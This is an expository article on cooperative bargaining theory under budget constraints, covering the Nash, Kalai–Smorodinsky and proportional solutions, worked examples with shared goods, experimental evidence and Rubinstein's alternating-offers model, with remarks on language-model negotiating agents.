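# Cooperative bargaining under budget constraints: the classical models and how well they predict language-model agents

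## What a bargaining problem is, and what a budget does to it

Cooperative bargaining theory is the branch of game theory that studies parties who can gain by acting together but want different terms. Examples include a buyer and a seller haggling over a house, a union and an employer, and towns that might share the cost of a bus service. The mathematician John Nash set out the modern form of the theory in 1950. Researchers now also use it to evaluate language-model agents, which are programs that use a large language model to choose what to say, what to offer and what to accept. In many such negotiations, at least one party has a budget, a fixed amount it can spend. The theory can account for this budget at several points, and its predictions depend on which one is used.

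### The parts of a bargaining problem

*A Non-Technical Introduction to Bargaining Theory* (Muthoo, 2000) starts with the sale of a house. Aruna will sell for £50,000 or more, and Mohan will pay up to £70,000. These are their reservation prices, the worst prices each would accept. Any price in between leaves both better off, so both want to trade, but Aruna wants a higher price and Mohan a lower one. The surplus, the total they gain by trading, is £20,000. At a price of £62,000, Aruna gets £12,000 of it and Mohan gets £8,000.

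Theorists describe the outcomes of house sales, wage talks and public works in the same way, by the utility each party gets, a number that is higher the more the party wants the outcome. A bargaining problem consists of a feasible set, which contains every pair of utilities (u1, u2) the two parties can reach together, and a disagreement point (d1, d2), which gives their utilities if talks fail. The Pareto frontier is the set of feasible outcomes where neither party can do better without the other doing worse. Bargaining is mostly about which of these outcomes to choose.

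*The Bargaining Problem* (Nash, 1950) assumes that the feasible set is convex, meaning that if two outcomes are possible, so is every point on the straight line between them, because the parties can always agree to let a lottery decide. It also allows each party's utility scale to be multiplied by any positive factor, since the numbers represent only that person's preferences, including preferences between gambles. Saying "she gained twice as much as he did" therefore has no meaning in Nash's framework unless some common measure, usually money, links the two scales.

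### Cooperative and non-cooperative models

A game is cooperative, in the technical sense, if the players can make enforceable agreements and irrevocable threats. This has little to do with goodwill. In a non-cooperative game the players cannot bind themselves, so an agreement holds only if keeping it suits everyone when the time comes. *The Work of John Nash in Game Theory* (Kuhn, Harsanyi and colleagues, 1994) credits Nash with the distinction.

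The two kinds of model also differ in what the theorist has to specify. A cooperative model of the house sale needs the reservation prices and a principle for dividing the £20,000. It leaves out who speaks first, how long a refusal delays the negotiation and whether anyone can walk away halfway through. A non-cooperative model includes these details, and the theorist works out what rational players would do at each step. *Two-Person Cooperative Games* (Nash, 1950) proposed deriving a solution both from general principles and from an explicit model of the negotiation. Game theorists call the attempt to connect the two approaches the Nash program.

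Binmore, Osborne and Rubinstein (1989), in *Noncooperative Models of Bargaining*, regard cooperative and non-cooperative models as complementary. They consider a non-cooperative model in a sense too special, because real bargainers rarely follow a procedure as exact as the one it specifies. Cooperative solutions are easy to apply, but there are many of them, and the description of the problem alone gives little help in choosing one. A model of the bargaining procedure can supply a reason to prefer one. Binmore and colleagues also stress that they are predicting agreements, not judging whether those agreements are just. Other writers read the same formulas as advice to a fair-minded arbitrator, and a formula that fails as a prediction may still be good advice.

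### Where a budget enters

The most obvious effect of a budget is to limit what the parties can buy. If two agents have a joint budget of 2 and every good costs 1 per unit, they can buy at most 2 units in total. A larger joint budget moves the Pareto frontier outwards.

A budget also fixes what an agent, or a group of agents, can do without the others. Martínez Mori and Toriello (2026), in *Linear Production Games with Non-transferable Utilities*, describe a bus agency that lives on a $1 fare from each of three riders. One rider lives in the suburbs and needs a long, expensive line. The other two live downtown, where a short line would serve them. If the agency spends all $3 on the long line, the downtown riders can point out that their own $2 would run the short line at a high frequency. Their money gives them a credible alternative, and it would do so even if they never used it. (Game theorists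 call the outcomes that no group can improve on by leaving the core.)

In a sale, a budget caps what the buyer can pay, which may be less than the buyer is willing to pay. *Bayesian Mechanism Design for Budget-Constrained Agents*, a 2011 paper on auctions, gives the example of the Kohinoor diamond, which most people would value at several million dollars, though few could pay even a fraction of that. Suppose that Mohan still values the house at £70,000 but can raise only £55,000. The surplus is still £20,000, but the price can now lie only between £50,000 and £55,000, so Aruna can get at most a quarter of the surplus. This limit helps Mohan by keeping the price down, but if he could raise only £45,000 there would be no sale, even though both would gain from one at a higher price.

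The cap matters in a different way when the parties are swapping goods and use cash to even things out. In Nash's own numerical example, two men, Bill and Jack, barter without money. Bill gives up a book, a whip, a ball and a bat for a pen, a toy and a knife, so Bill gains 12 and Jack gains 5. The ball is worth 2 to Bill and only 1 to Jack, but Bill gives it up because he can compensate Jack only with goods. If the numbers are sums of money and Bill has enough cash, he can keep the ball and pay Jack 1.50 instead, which makes each of them better off by 0.50. With less than 1 in cash, he could not make up for the missing ball, so he would still have to hand it over for Jack to keep his gain of 5. Transferable utility is the assumption that parties can move gains between them freely, usually as money. When payments are capped, this assumption holds only up to the cap.

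Finally, a budget can serve as a claim. An executor might give one heir 60 tokens and another 40, then price the items in an estate so that the heirs' purchases exactly use up the estate. The tokens measure how much of the estate each heir is entitled to. They buy nothing else, so an heir who leaves some unspent gives up part of the inheritance.

The tokens raise a question that anyone modelling a budget has to answer, which is whether unspent money has value. It does for Mohan, who keeps every pound he gets off the price. It also does in the standard model of a bidder with a budget, where utility falls one for one with the payment and drops to minus infinity if the payment exceeds the budget. Other models give savings no value. In *Mechanism Design via Market Clearing-Prices for Value Maximizers* (2026), a buyer's utility is the total value of what it gets, provided that it stays within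 its budget and earns a required return on what it spends. Such a buyer has no reason to hold out for a discount unless the savings buy something else or help it meet the required return, so an agent that values savings will bargain harder with the same budget.

Models also differ in how strict the budget is. *From Welfare to Utility* (2026), which studies a buyer purchasing from several sellers, distinguishes a hard budget, which the buyer may never exceed, from a soft one, which must hold only on average. A hard budget is natural for a single deal, but a soft one can make sense for someone who repeatedly buys the same kind of thing, since underspending in one round may offset overspending in another.

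### Private goods, shared goods and clashing tastes

A house is a private good because if Mohan has it, Aruna does not. A bus line is a shared good because once somebody funds it, everyone in the group enjoys or suffers it. Nash's simplest case assumes that neither party can affect the other's well-being without consent. This assumption can fail with shared goods. An agent who alone pays for a street lamp also lights the neighbour's path, which improves the neighbour's disagreement point, meaning what the neighbour gets without a deal.

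How much there is to gain also depends on two features of preferences. One is whether the goods are complements, meaning that they are worth more together than apart. Suppose two neighbours each have a budget of 1, and a pump and a hose cost 1 each and are useless separately. Alone, each neighbour can buy only one of the two, which is worth nothing without the other. Together they can buy both and share them, so the entire value is surplus. In the extreme case, called Leontief utility, goods are useful only in fixed proportions.

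Two agents have conflicting preferences over a good when one wants money spent on it and the other values it less, or dislikes it. In one of Martínez Mori and Toriello's examples, two players value a unit of a good at 2/3 and a third values it at −2/3, so every unit the pair funds harms the third player. Complements tend to make pooling money attractive, but conflict limits what pooling can achieve. Both are present when neighbours agree that they need a pump and a hose but disagree about whose garden to put them in.

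### A running example

In a small case adapted from another of Martínez Mori and Toriello's examples, two agents can fund three shared goods, A, B and C, in any quantity, at a price of 1 per unit. Agent 1 values a unit of A at 1, of B at 0 and of C at 2/3. Agent 2 values them at 0, 1 and 2/3. A and B could be bus lines that serve one agent each, and C a less convenient line that serves both. Agent 1 has a budget of 1.2 and agent 2 has 0.8. Neither agent can exceed its budget, and unspent money is worth nothing.

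Agent 1 gets a utility of 1 from each unit of money spent on A, 2/3 from each unit spent on C, and nothing from B. Agent 2 gets 1 per unit from B, 2/3 from C, and nothing from A. Without a deal, each agent funds its favourite, so the disagreement point is (1.2, 0.8).

With a deal they have 2 to spend. Write a, b and c for the amounts that go to the three goods. Then

u1 = a + (2/3)c and u2 = b + (2/3)c, with a + b + c ≤ 2.

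No efficient plan funds both A and B, because moving a small amount e from each to C would lose each agent e and gain them (4/3)e. Efficient plans therefore spend the whole budget of 2 on C and at most one of the favourites. If that favourite is A, each unit of money moved from A to C lowers agent 1's utility by 1/3 and raises agent 2's by 2/3, so these plans lie on the line 2·u1 + u2 = 4, from (2, 0) to (4/3, 4/3). If it is B, they lie on the line u1 + 2·u2 = 4, from (4/3, 4/3) to (0, 2). The Pareto frontier consists of these two segments, which meet in a corner at (4/3, 4/3), where all the money goes to C.

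| Plan | Spending on A, B, C | Utility of agent 1 | Utility of agent 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No deal | 1.2, 0.8, 0 | 1.2 | 0.8 |
| Everything on A | 2, 0, 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Best for agent 1 that leaves agent 2 no worse off | 0.8, 0, 1.2 | 1.6 | 0.8 |
| Everything on C | 0, 0, 2 | 4/3 | 4/3 |
| Best for agent 2 that leaves agent 1 no worse off | 0, 0.2, 1.8 | 1.2 | 1.4 |
| Everything on B | 0, 2, 0 | 0 | 2 |

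Spending all the money on C leaves both agents better off than spending separately, although C is neither agent's first choice. Agent 1 gains 2/15, about 0.13, and agent 2 gains 8/15, about 0.53. Agent 1 might object that it contributes more money but gains less. It could ask to spend some of the money on A, and any efficient plan between the third and fifth rows of the table would still leave neither agent worse off than no deal. Rules of division prescribe or predict which of these plans the agents choose.

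Martínez Mori and Toriello gave each agent a budget of 1. The problem is then symmetric, and any rule that treats the agents equally selects the plan that spends everything on C. Moving 0.2 from agent 2 to agent 1 changes the disagreement point but not the frontier, because the total is still 2. If agent 1 had more than 4/3 of that 2, it would do better alone than under the all-C plan and would refuse it, though the two agents could still agree on other plans.

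The example also shows why binding agreements matter. Suppose the two agree on C and agent 2 pays in its 0.8, but agent 1 spends its 1.2 on A. Agent 1 ends up with 1.2 + (2/3)(0.8), or about 1.73, well above the 4/3 it would get by keeping the agreement. Agent 2 ends up with about 0.53, less than the 0.8 it would have had alone. Agent 2 also has an incentive to break the agreement. If both break it, they are back at (1.2, 0.8), as in the Prisoner's Dilemma.

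### Fit with language-model agents

Nash assumed bargainers who are highly rational, compare their own desires accurately, know each other's tastes and have equal skill. A language-model agent may not meet any of these assumptions. Its preferences often come from a written instruction, and it has to apply them consistently throughout the negotiation, whatever the other side writes. It also has to calculate correctly. In the running example, an agent that only compares 1 with 2/3 will miss the better plan.

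In other respects, the models may suit software better than people. A designer can state the utilities exactly, fix who speaks when, and connect the agents to a payment system that rejects any transfer above the limit and carries out a deal once both have accepted. The budget is then hard and the agreement binding, whatever the agents write to each other. Equal bargaining skill is harder to arrange. Binmore and colleagues deliberately leave how to bargain better to psychology, so if one language model negotiates better than another, their theory does not predict how much the weaker one will lose.

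## Three rules for dividing the gains

In the running example, every efficient plan between (1.6, 0.8) and (1.2, 1.4) leaves both agents at least as well off as no deal. A bargaining rule narrows this range to one outcome. It is a function that takes a feasible set and a disagreement point and returns one feasible pair of utilities. Theorists usually defend a rule by listing properties that a reasonable agreement should have, called axioms, and proving that only that rule satisfies them all. *Cooperative Game Theoretical Approaches to Negotiation and Group Decision* (Kıbrıs, 2008) surveys many such rules. Three are standard, and each violates an axiom that another satisfies.

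### The Nash solution

Nash's rule maximizes the product of the two parties' gains over the disagreement point:

maximize (u1 − d1)(u2 − d2), with u1 ≥ d1 and u2 ≥ d2.

A product is small when either factor is small, so the rule avoids agreements that leave one party with almost no gain. Nash did not start from the product, however. He derived it from four axioms:

- Efficiency: the agreement lies on the Pareto frontier.
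- Symmetry: if the two parties' positions are interchangeable, they get the same utility.
- Scale invariance: changing the zero point or the unit of one party's utility scale does not change the actual agreement.
- Independence of irrelevant alternatives: if the parties would agree on some outcome, and other outcomes then become unavailable, they still agree on it.

The proof first uses scale invariance to shift and stretch the two utility scales so that the disagreement point is (0, 0) and the outcome with the largest product is (1, 1). No feasible outcome can then have utilities that add up to more than 2. If one did, convexity would make the whole line segment from (1, 1) to that outcome feasible, and points on it close to (1, 1) would have a product above 1. (A step that adds p to one utility and q to the other changes the product by p + q + pq, which is positive for small steps along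 this segment because p + q is positive.) The feasible set therefore fits inside a larger, symmetric set bounded by the line u1 + u2 = 2. In that larger set, efficiency and symmetry allow only (1, 1). The original set also contains (1, 1), so by independence (1, 1) is its solution too.

In the running example, with budgets of 1.2 and 0.8, plans that fund A and C lie on the line 2·u1 + u2 = 4. On this line, the product of the agents' gains is (u1 − 1.2)(3.2 − 2·u1), which is largest when u1 = 1.4 and u2 = 1.2. The agents reach this point by spending 1.8 on C and 0.2 on A. The product is then 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.08, compared with about 0.071 if they spend everything on C.

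Agent 2 gains twice as much as agent 1 because, on this part of the frontier, raising agent 1's utility by one unit lowers agent 2's by two. If we double all of agent 1's utilities, the trade-off becomes one for one and the two gains become equal. In general, the utilities can be rescaled so that the Nash solution both equalizes the gains and maximizes their sum.

### The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution

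The Nash solution can leave an agent worse off when a new option is added, even if all the old options remain. Suppose two agents share a budget of 1, and each gets 0 without a deal. Spending the whole budget on good X gives them utilities of (1, 0), on Y (0, 1), and on Z (0.75, 0.75). They can also mix the goods. The Nash solution is to spend everything on Z. Then a new good, W, becomes available, which gives (1, 0.7) for the whole budget. The product of the utilities is 0.7 for W and about 0.56 for Z, so the Nash solution moves to W. Agent 2's utility drops from 0.75 to 0.7, so it would have a reason to conceal W if it learned about it first.

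Kalai and Smorodinsky (1975), in *Other Solutions to Nash's Bargaining Problem*, proposed a different set of four axioms. They kept efficiency, symmetry and scale invariance but replaced independence with individual monotonicity: if the feasible set grows and the other party's best possible outcome stays the same, a party must not lose. Here "best possible" means the most a party can get while the other still gets at least its disagreement utility. Write these maxima as m1 and m2. The only rule that satisfies the four axioms picks the efficient outcome at which

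(u1 − d1)/(m1 − d1) = (u2 − d2)/(m2 − d2).

Each party thus gets the same fraction of its largest possible gain. In the example with W, each agent's best possible outcome is 1, both before and after W appears. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives each agent 0.75 before W appears and about 0.77 after, when they spend roughly 77% of the budget on W and the rest on Y.

In the running example, agent 1 can get at most 1.6 and agent 2 at most 1.4, so their largest possible gains are 0.4 and 0.6. The rule gives each agent 4/7 of its largest possible gain, for utilities of about (1.43, 1.14). The agents spend about 1.71 on C and 0.29 on A, slightly more on A than under Nash.

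Under the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule, outcomes nobody would choose can affect the agreement. Suppose joint plans may no longer include B, though agent 2 can still buy it alone. Neither the Nash plan nor the Kalai–Smorodinsky plan includes any B, and the Nash solution does not change. But agent 2's best possible outcome falls from 1.4 to 4/3, so the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution shifts to (1.44, 1.12). Whether this is a flaw depends on how one sees bargaining. Agent 2 might reasonably ask for compensation for losing the chance of 1.4, and agent 1 might reply that it would never have offered 1.4.

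### The proportional solution

The last example, taken in reverse, shows that an agent can also lose under the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution when the feasible set grows. Allowing B in joint plans adds options but lowers agent 1's utility from 1.44 to 1.43. Individual monotonicity permits this because agent 2's best possible outcome has risen. A stricter axiom, strong monotonicity, requires that no agent lose when the feasible set grows and the disagreement point stays the same.

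The rules in Kalai (1977), *Proportional Solutions to Bargaining Situations*, meet this requirement by fixing the ratio of the gains in advance. They choose the largest t for which the outcome

u1 = d1 + p1·t, u2 = d2 + p2·t

is feasible, where p1 and p2 are positive numbers that do not depend on the problem. With p1 = p2, this is the equal-gains solution, which many authors call egalitarian. It equalizes what the parties gain from the deal, not what they have at the end. In the running example, each agent gains 4/15, or about 0.27, and the utilities are about (1.47, 1.07). The agents spend 1.6 on C and 0.4 on A.

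Proportional rules are not scale invariant, because they compare the parties' gains, which requires a common measure of utility. Kıbrıs illustrates this with a negotiation between the European Union and a candidate country over a tariff t, between 0 and 1, on the candidate's imports from the Union. The Union's payoff is 1 − t, the candidate's is t, and both get 0 if talks fail. All three rules recommend a tariff of 1/2. Writing the Union's payoff as 2(1 − t) does not change its preferences, and the Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky tariffs stay at 1/2. The equal-gains tariff rises to 2/3, which is worse for the Union, because its gains now count double. Vartiainen (2012), in *Lecture notes on Bargaining and the Nash Program*, concludes that the rule is hard to justify on behavioural grounds. The objection is much weaker when both parties' payoffs are sums of money that each can see.

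Another, smaller drawback of the equal-gains solution is that it can make one agent worse off without helping the other. Suppose that in the running example C were worth 1 per unit to both agents, as much as their favourites. Spending the whole 2 on C would then be best for both, with utilities of (2, 2), and the Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky solutions would select it. But agent 1 would gain 0.8 and agent 2 would gain 1.2. To keep the gains equal, the equal-gains solution moves 0.4 from C to A, which lowers agent 2's utility by 0.4 and leaves agent 1's unchanged. The rule guarantees only weak efficiency, meaning that no other outcome is better for both agents at once. This problem does not arise in the original example.

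### What a larger budget buys

A fourth rule, which Kıbrıs calls utilitarian, maximizes the sum u1 + u2 and ignores the disagreement point. It is a useful comparison because a budget cannot strengthen an agent's position under this rule. The table gives the results for the original budgets and for a more unequal pair, 1.5 and 0.5.

| Rule | Budgets 1.2 and 0.8: utilities | Spending on A and C | Budgets 1.5 and 0.5: utilities | Spending on A and C |
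|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nash | (1.40, 1.20) | 0.20, 1.80 | (1.625, 0.75) | 0.875, 1.125 |
| Kalai–Smorodinsky | (1.43, 1.14) | 0.29, 1.71 | (1.625, 0.75) | 0.875, 1.125 |
| Equal gains | (1.47, 1.07) | 0.40, 1.60 | (1.67, 0.67) | 1.00, 1.00 |
| Largest sum | (4/3, 4/3) | 0, 2 | (4/3, 4/3) | 0, 2 |

The total is still 2 and only the disagreement point moves, but this shifts the agreement towards agent 1 under the three standard rules. The utilitarian rule picks the same plan as before, which agent 1 would refuse because it can now get 1.5 alone. Maximizing the sum without leaving either agent worse off than no deal gives (1.5, 1.0), so agent 2 gets the entire gain.

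One can also read these plans as matching agreements. Agent 2 puts its whole budget into C, and agent 1 adds a fixed amount for each of those units and spends the rest on A. Agent 2 gains if agent 1 adds more than 0.5 per unit, and agent 1 gains if it adds less than 2. The Nash solution sets this amount at 1.25, the midpoint of the two limits, and the equal-gains solution sets it at 1.

With the Nash matching rate, if the budgets are b1 and b2, the utilities are

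u1 = b1 + b2/4, u2 = 1.5·b2.

These formulas hold as long as agent 1 can afford the match, which requires b1 to be at least 1.25 times b2. If agent 1's budget grows beyond that while agent 2's stays the same, agent 1 spends all the extra money on A and agent 2 gets nothing from it. The gains depend only on the smaller budget, which is why agent 1 ends up with more when the split is 1.5 to 0.5 but gains less from the deal than it did before (0.125 instead of 0.2). Between equal budgets and the 1.25 ratio, the Nash solution stays at the all-C plan, so a small advantage in money brings agent 1 nothing, whereas the other two standard rules respond to any advantage.

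The matching rates also show why the Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky solutions differ in one case but not the other. With budgets of 1.5 and 0.5, agent 1 could afford even the highest acceptable match, which would cost it 1.0. All the acceptable efficient plans lie on one straight line, and both rules choose its midpoint. With budgets of 1.2 and 0.8, the highest acceptable match would cost 1.6, more than agent 1 has. This lowers the best outcome agent 2 can get from 1.6 to 1.4, so the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives agent 2 less. The Nash solution is unaffected because the limit removes only outcomes that would give agent 2 more than the Nash solution does.

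If one plan were best for both agents, the Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky rules would both pick it, whatever the budgets. When the agents' preferences conflict, the two rules can pick different plans, and how much their choices differ also depends on the shape of the frontier. When the parties can transfer gains one for one, as in a house sale with enough cash, all three rules split the surplus equally.

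### Unequal bargaining power

Symmetry is reasonable if everything that distinguishes the parties is already in the feasible set and the disagreement point. If one of them is also a better negotiator, or has some recognized claim to a larger share, theorists often drop the axiom. The remaining three axioms lead to the weighted Nash solution, which maximizes

(u1 − d1)^w1 · (u2 − d2)^w2,

where the weights w1 and w2 are positive and add up to 1. If two risk-neutral parties divide a pie of size 1 and get nothing without a deal, each one's share equals its weight. Vazirani (2009), in *2-Player Nash and Nonsymmetric Bargaining Games*, describes a result of Kalai's that gives the weights a more concrete meaning. When they stand in a ratio of whole numbers, such as 3 to 2, the solution is the same as in an ordinary Nash problem with three copies of one party and two of the other.

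It is tempting to use budgets as the weights. In the running example this means 0.6 and 0.4, and agent 1's utility rises from 1.40 to 1.44 while agent 2's falls from 1.20 to 1.12. But agent 1's money then counts twice, first in what it can do alone and again in its weight. That may be appropriate if the parties think contributions should earn a return. It is not something the model can decide. (In certain markets where budgets are claims on a common stock of goods, there is a better reason for using them as weights.)

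Weights also make the theory harder to test, because every efficient agreement at which both parties gain fits some choice of weights. Weights chosen after the fact therefore explain nothing, and they need a source independent of the agreement, such as the parties' patience. When parties take turns making offers and delay makes an agreement worth less to them, the more patient party has the larger weight.

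### Goods that come in whole units

So far the agents could buy any fraction of a good. Suppose instead that A, B and C come only in whole units, still at a price of 1, and that the budgets are again 1.2 and 0.8. On its own, agent 1 can buy one unit of A, but agent 2 can't buy anything. The disagreement point is now (1, 0), so a fairly small difference in budgets creates a large difference in bargaining position.

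Together they can buy two units. One unit each of A and C gives (5/3, 2/3), and two units of C give (4/3, 4/3). The gains over (1, 0) are (2/3, 2/3) and (1/3, 4/3), and the product is 4/9 in both cases. No other purchase has as large a product, so the Nash rule selects both, and the agents disagree about which is better. The Kalai–Smorodinsky rule selects none, since no purchase gives the agents equal fractions of their largest possible gains. The equal-gains rule selects one unit each of A and C, but only because that purchase happens to give equal gains in this example.

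The agents can solve this problem by tossing a coin. If they agree to buy A and C on heads and two units of C on tails, their expected utilities are (1.5, 1), and the product of their gains rises to 0.5. This agreement is the Nash solution once lotteries are allowed. Lotteries make the feasible set convex, so all three rules give a single answer again. Lotteries are not always needed, even when goods are indivisible. In the barter between Bill and Jack, the product is largest at a trade they can make without one.

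Xu and Yoshihara (2020) point out in *Nonconvex Bargaining Problems* that this repair works only if the parties can use lotteries and judge them by their expected utility. Researchers have questioned both assumptions. In the example, the agreement must also bind both agents after the toss, because the one who loses may want to reopen the deal. Without lotteries, theorists can let the Nash rule return a set of outcomes or add a way to break ties. If there are only finitely many outcomes, they may also have to redefine the other two rules.

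### Prediction or advice

Binmore and colleagues use the rules to predict agreements, while other writers treat them as advice. Nash's wording allows both readings. He describes a solution as what each party "should expect to get", which is a prediction, but he also describes the outcomes the parties might agree on as fair bargains.

The case for reading the rules as predictions assumes that the parties are rational. Parties who understand their situation should not leave gains unclaimed, and parties in the same position have no reason to accept different shares. Models with explicit offers also lead to the Nash solution under some conditions, without assuming that anyone cares about fairness. Independence of irrelevant alternatives is harder to defend as a prediction because, as Vartiainen notes, an alternative can matter strategically even if nobody chooses it. He finds the axiom more convincing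 if an arbitrator proposes the solution, because an arbitrator, like a single consistent decision-maker, should not abandon the best option just because a worse one is no longer available.

As advice, the rules have other weaknesses. They use only utilities, so two disputes with the same numbers get the same answer, even if one party earned its money and the other stole it. In the running example, an arbitrator who follows any of the rules ignores who paid for what, except through the disagreement point. An arbitrator also has to learn the utilities from parties who may not report them honestly. In the tariff negotiation, if the candidate becomes risk-averse, so that its payoff changes from t to the square root of t, the Nash tariff falls from 1/2 to 1/3, and the tariff under the other two rules is 0.38. A risk-averse candidate therefore does better by pretending to be comfortable with risk.

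Experiments with people give the predictive reading mixed support. Navarro and Veszteg (2020), in *On the empirical validity of axioms in unstructured bargaining*, had 210 participants in Paris and Tokyo, nearly all of them students, bargain in pairs over 150 virtual hens, whose eggs they could sell for real money. Each pair had five minutes to exchange messages and proposals, and an on-screen calculator showed what both would earn from any division. The 12 situations varied in the hens' productivity, the taxes and the payoffs without a deal. The agreements were consistent with efficiency, symmetry, independence and monotonicity, but not with scale invariance, the axiom that follows most directly from utility theory. Participants tended to equalize the money they earned, and the Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky solutions predicted poorly. These results count against the common practice of putting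 money into the Nash formula to predict what people do. They do not refute utility theory, since people who care about equality may have utilities that differ from their earnings.

Equal earnings were the most common agreement, and a significant fraction of pairs chose them even when one party would have earned more without a deal. Such agreements were rare when that party had to give up 62% or more of its disagreement payoff. A rule called deal-me-out was the best predictor, as measured by average distance from the actual agreements. It picks the division closest to equal earnings that leaves neither party worse off than with no deal.

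In the running example, a larger share of the money helps an agent only by improving what it can get alone, so people who pay little attention to disagreement payoffs will also pay little attention to budgets. *How fully do people exploit their bargaining position?* (Anbarci and Feltovich, 2017) measured how strongly people respond to disagreement payoffs. When risk-neutral parties divide a fixed sum of money, the standard solutions all imply that one more unit of disagreement payoff adds half a unit to a party's share. Participants earned their disagreement payoffs by doing a repetitive task, which should have made them more willing to use the advantage. They still responded less than the theory predicts, especially when both had to name their demands at the same time without negotiating. Their response came close to the prediction only when they could exchange proposals freely and one of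 them had a disagreement payoff of more than half the total, so that an equal split would have paid that person less than disagreeing.

If the utilities in the running example were cash payments, these results would suggest a different agreement from those the three standard rules give. With budgets of 1.2 and 0.8, both equal earnings and deal-me-out lead to the all-C plan, at (4/3, 4/3). With budgets of 1.5 and 0.5, deal-me-out gives (1.5, 1.0), so the richer agent gains nothing, whereas the Nash solution gives it 1.625. Some pairs might stay at (4/3, 4/3), since the richer agent would get only 11% less than it could get alone.

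## Offers, counter-offers and the cost of delay

The three rules select an agreement but don't describe the talks that lead to it. In 1982 the economist Ariel Rubinstein published a non-cooperative model of those talks, in which two parties take turns making offers and each refusal delays agreement. The model has only one equilibrium under fairly mild conditions, so it predicts both what each party gets and how long they take to agree. Several research groups have compared language-model agents with these predictions.

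### Rubinstein's game

In the house sale, Aruna and Mohan have a surplus of £20,000 to divide. Aruna names a price. If Mohan accepts, the sale goes through at once. If he refuses, some time passes and he names a price, which Aruna can accept or refuse. They can continue taking turns without limit. Neither is bound by earlier offers, and if they never agree, both get nothing.

A discount factor d, between 0 and 1, measures how patient a party is. A gain that arrives one round later is worth d times as much, so with d = 0.9, £10,000 in the next round is worth £9,000 now.

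If the parties believed every threat, almost any price could result. Mohan could announce that he will refuse to pay more than £51,000. But if Aruna then asks for £52,000, Mohan gains £18,000 by accepting. If he refuses, he can gain at most £19,000 one round later, which is worth £17,100 now, so he would not carry out the threat. Rubinstein therefore looked for a subgame-perfect equilibrium, a pair of strategies that neither party would want to abandon at any point, including points the talks never reach.

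In this equilibrium, each proposer offers the other party exactly what that party could get by refusing. Let x be the share of the surplus that Aruna keeps when she proposes, and y the share that Mohan keeps when he does. If their discount factors are d1 and d2, then

1 − x = d2·y and 1 − y = d1·x.

The first equation makes Mohan indifferent between accepting and waiting for his own turn, and the second does the same for Aruna. Together they give

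x = (1 − d2)/(1 − d1·d2),

which simplifies to 1/(1 + d) if both have the same discount factor d. With d = 0.9, Aruna keeps 52.6% of the surplus, or £10,526, and asks for £60,526. Mohan's gain of £9,474 is exactly 0.9 times the £10,526 he could keep as the next proposer, so he accepts in the first round. If Mohan had made the first offer, the price would have been £59,474.

Binmore and colleagues reproduce a short proof by Avner Shaked and John Sutton that there is no other equilibrium. When both players have the same d, let M and m be the largest and smallest shares a proposer gets in any equilibrium. A responder who refuses can get at most dM, so the proposer can secure at least 1 − dM. The responder is also sure of at least dm, so the proposer gets at most 1 − dm. The gap M − m is therefore at most d(M − m), and since d is less than 1, the gap must be zero.

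Patience can matter more than the first move. If Mohan's discount factor is 0.8 and Aruna's is still 0.9, she gets 71% of the surplus (a price of £64,286) when she proposes first and 64% (£62,857) when he does. Even when he proposes first, she does better than she did against an equally patient Mohan.

### Why the split approaches the Nash solution

The advantage of going first shrinks as the parties discount later payoffs less. With a common discount factor of 0.99, Aruna keeps 50.3%, and as d approaches 1 her share approaches one half, which is the Nash solution when the parties can divide the surplus in money. Binmore, Rubinstein and Wolinsky (1986), in *The Nash Bargaining Solution in Economic Modelling*, showed that this link to the Nash solution is more general. They studied two reasons to settle, impatience and the risk that talks break down.

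The argument is simplest for the risk of breakdown. Suppose that after each refusal the talks collapse with probability p, leaving both agents at the disagreement point. Let g1 and g2 be the agents' gains over that point under agent 1's proposal, and h1 and h2 their gains under agent 2's. The indifference equations are now

h1 = (1 − p)·g1 and g2 = (1 − p)·h2.

It follows that g1·g2 = h1·h2, so both proposals give the same product of gains. They lie on the frontier, on either side of the point where this product is largest. As p falls towards zero, both proposals converge to that point, which is the Nash solution.

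In the running example with shared goods and budgets of 1.2 and 0.8, each agent would spend its own money if bargaining broke down. If p is 10%, agent 1 proposes a plan worth (1.41, 1.18) and agent 2 proposes one worth (1.39, 1.22). The Nash solution, (1.40, 1.20), lies between them.

When impatience creates the pressure to agree and one party is more patient, the outcome approaches the weighted Nash solution as rounds get shorter. The weights are inversely proportional to the parties' discount rates, the rates at which gains lose value over time. If Aruna and Mohan keep the discount rates implied by their discount factors of 0.9 and 0.8 but make offers more and more quickly, Aruna's share approaches 68%, whoever makes the first offer.

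The effect of a budget depends on when an agent can spend it alone. In the breakdown example, a larger budget increases what agent 1 gets if talks collapse, and so increases its share. But the budget is an outside option if talks never collapse by accident, the agents get nothing while they talk, and an agent has to walk away to spend its own money. In their 1989 survey, Binmore and colleagues explain that an outside option has no effect unless it is better than what the agent would get by continuing to bargain, because a threat to leave for something worse is not credible.

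With equal patience and very short rounds, the agents would then choose the all-C plan, worth 4/3 to each. Agent 1 could get only 1.2 alone, so its larger budget gains it nothing. If the budgets are 1.5 and 0.5, agent 1 can credibly threaten to leave, but it gets only the 1.5 it could get alone, and agent 2 gets 1.0. Deal-me-out, the best predictor in Navarro and Veszteg's experiment, selects the same plans. A modeller who treats the same budget as a breakdown payoff will predict a larger gain from having money.

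If each round costs each party a fixed sum instead of a fraction of its gain, the party with the lower cost gets the entire surplus when it proposes first. If the costs are equal, there are many equilibria, and when the common cost is small, some of them involve delay. The result can also fail when offers must be in whole units of currency. If two parties divide one dollar in whole cents and their common discount factor is above 0.99, any division can be an equilibrium. This is a concern for software agents, which can exchange offers within seconds and so may lose almost nothing by waiting.

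A deadline shifts the advantage to whoever makes the last offer. In the final round, the proposer can demand nearly everything, because the responder gets nothing by refusing. With ten rounds and a discount factor of d = 0.9, backward induction gives the first proposer only 34% of the surplus.

### When one party knows more

In Rubinstein's model, the parties know each other's preferences. Suppose instead that Aruna cannot tell whether Mohan values the house at £70,000 or £55,000, and that she would sell it to him for £54,000 in the next round if he refused her current offer. If he values it at £70,000 and d = 0.9, he could gain £16,000 by waiting, which is worth £14,400 now. Aruna can therefore ask for no more than £55,600 if she wants him to accept immediately. If d = 0.5, she could ask for £62,000, because the gain from pretending to have the lower value and waiting would be worth only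 £8,000 to him now.

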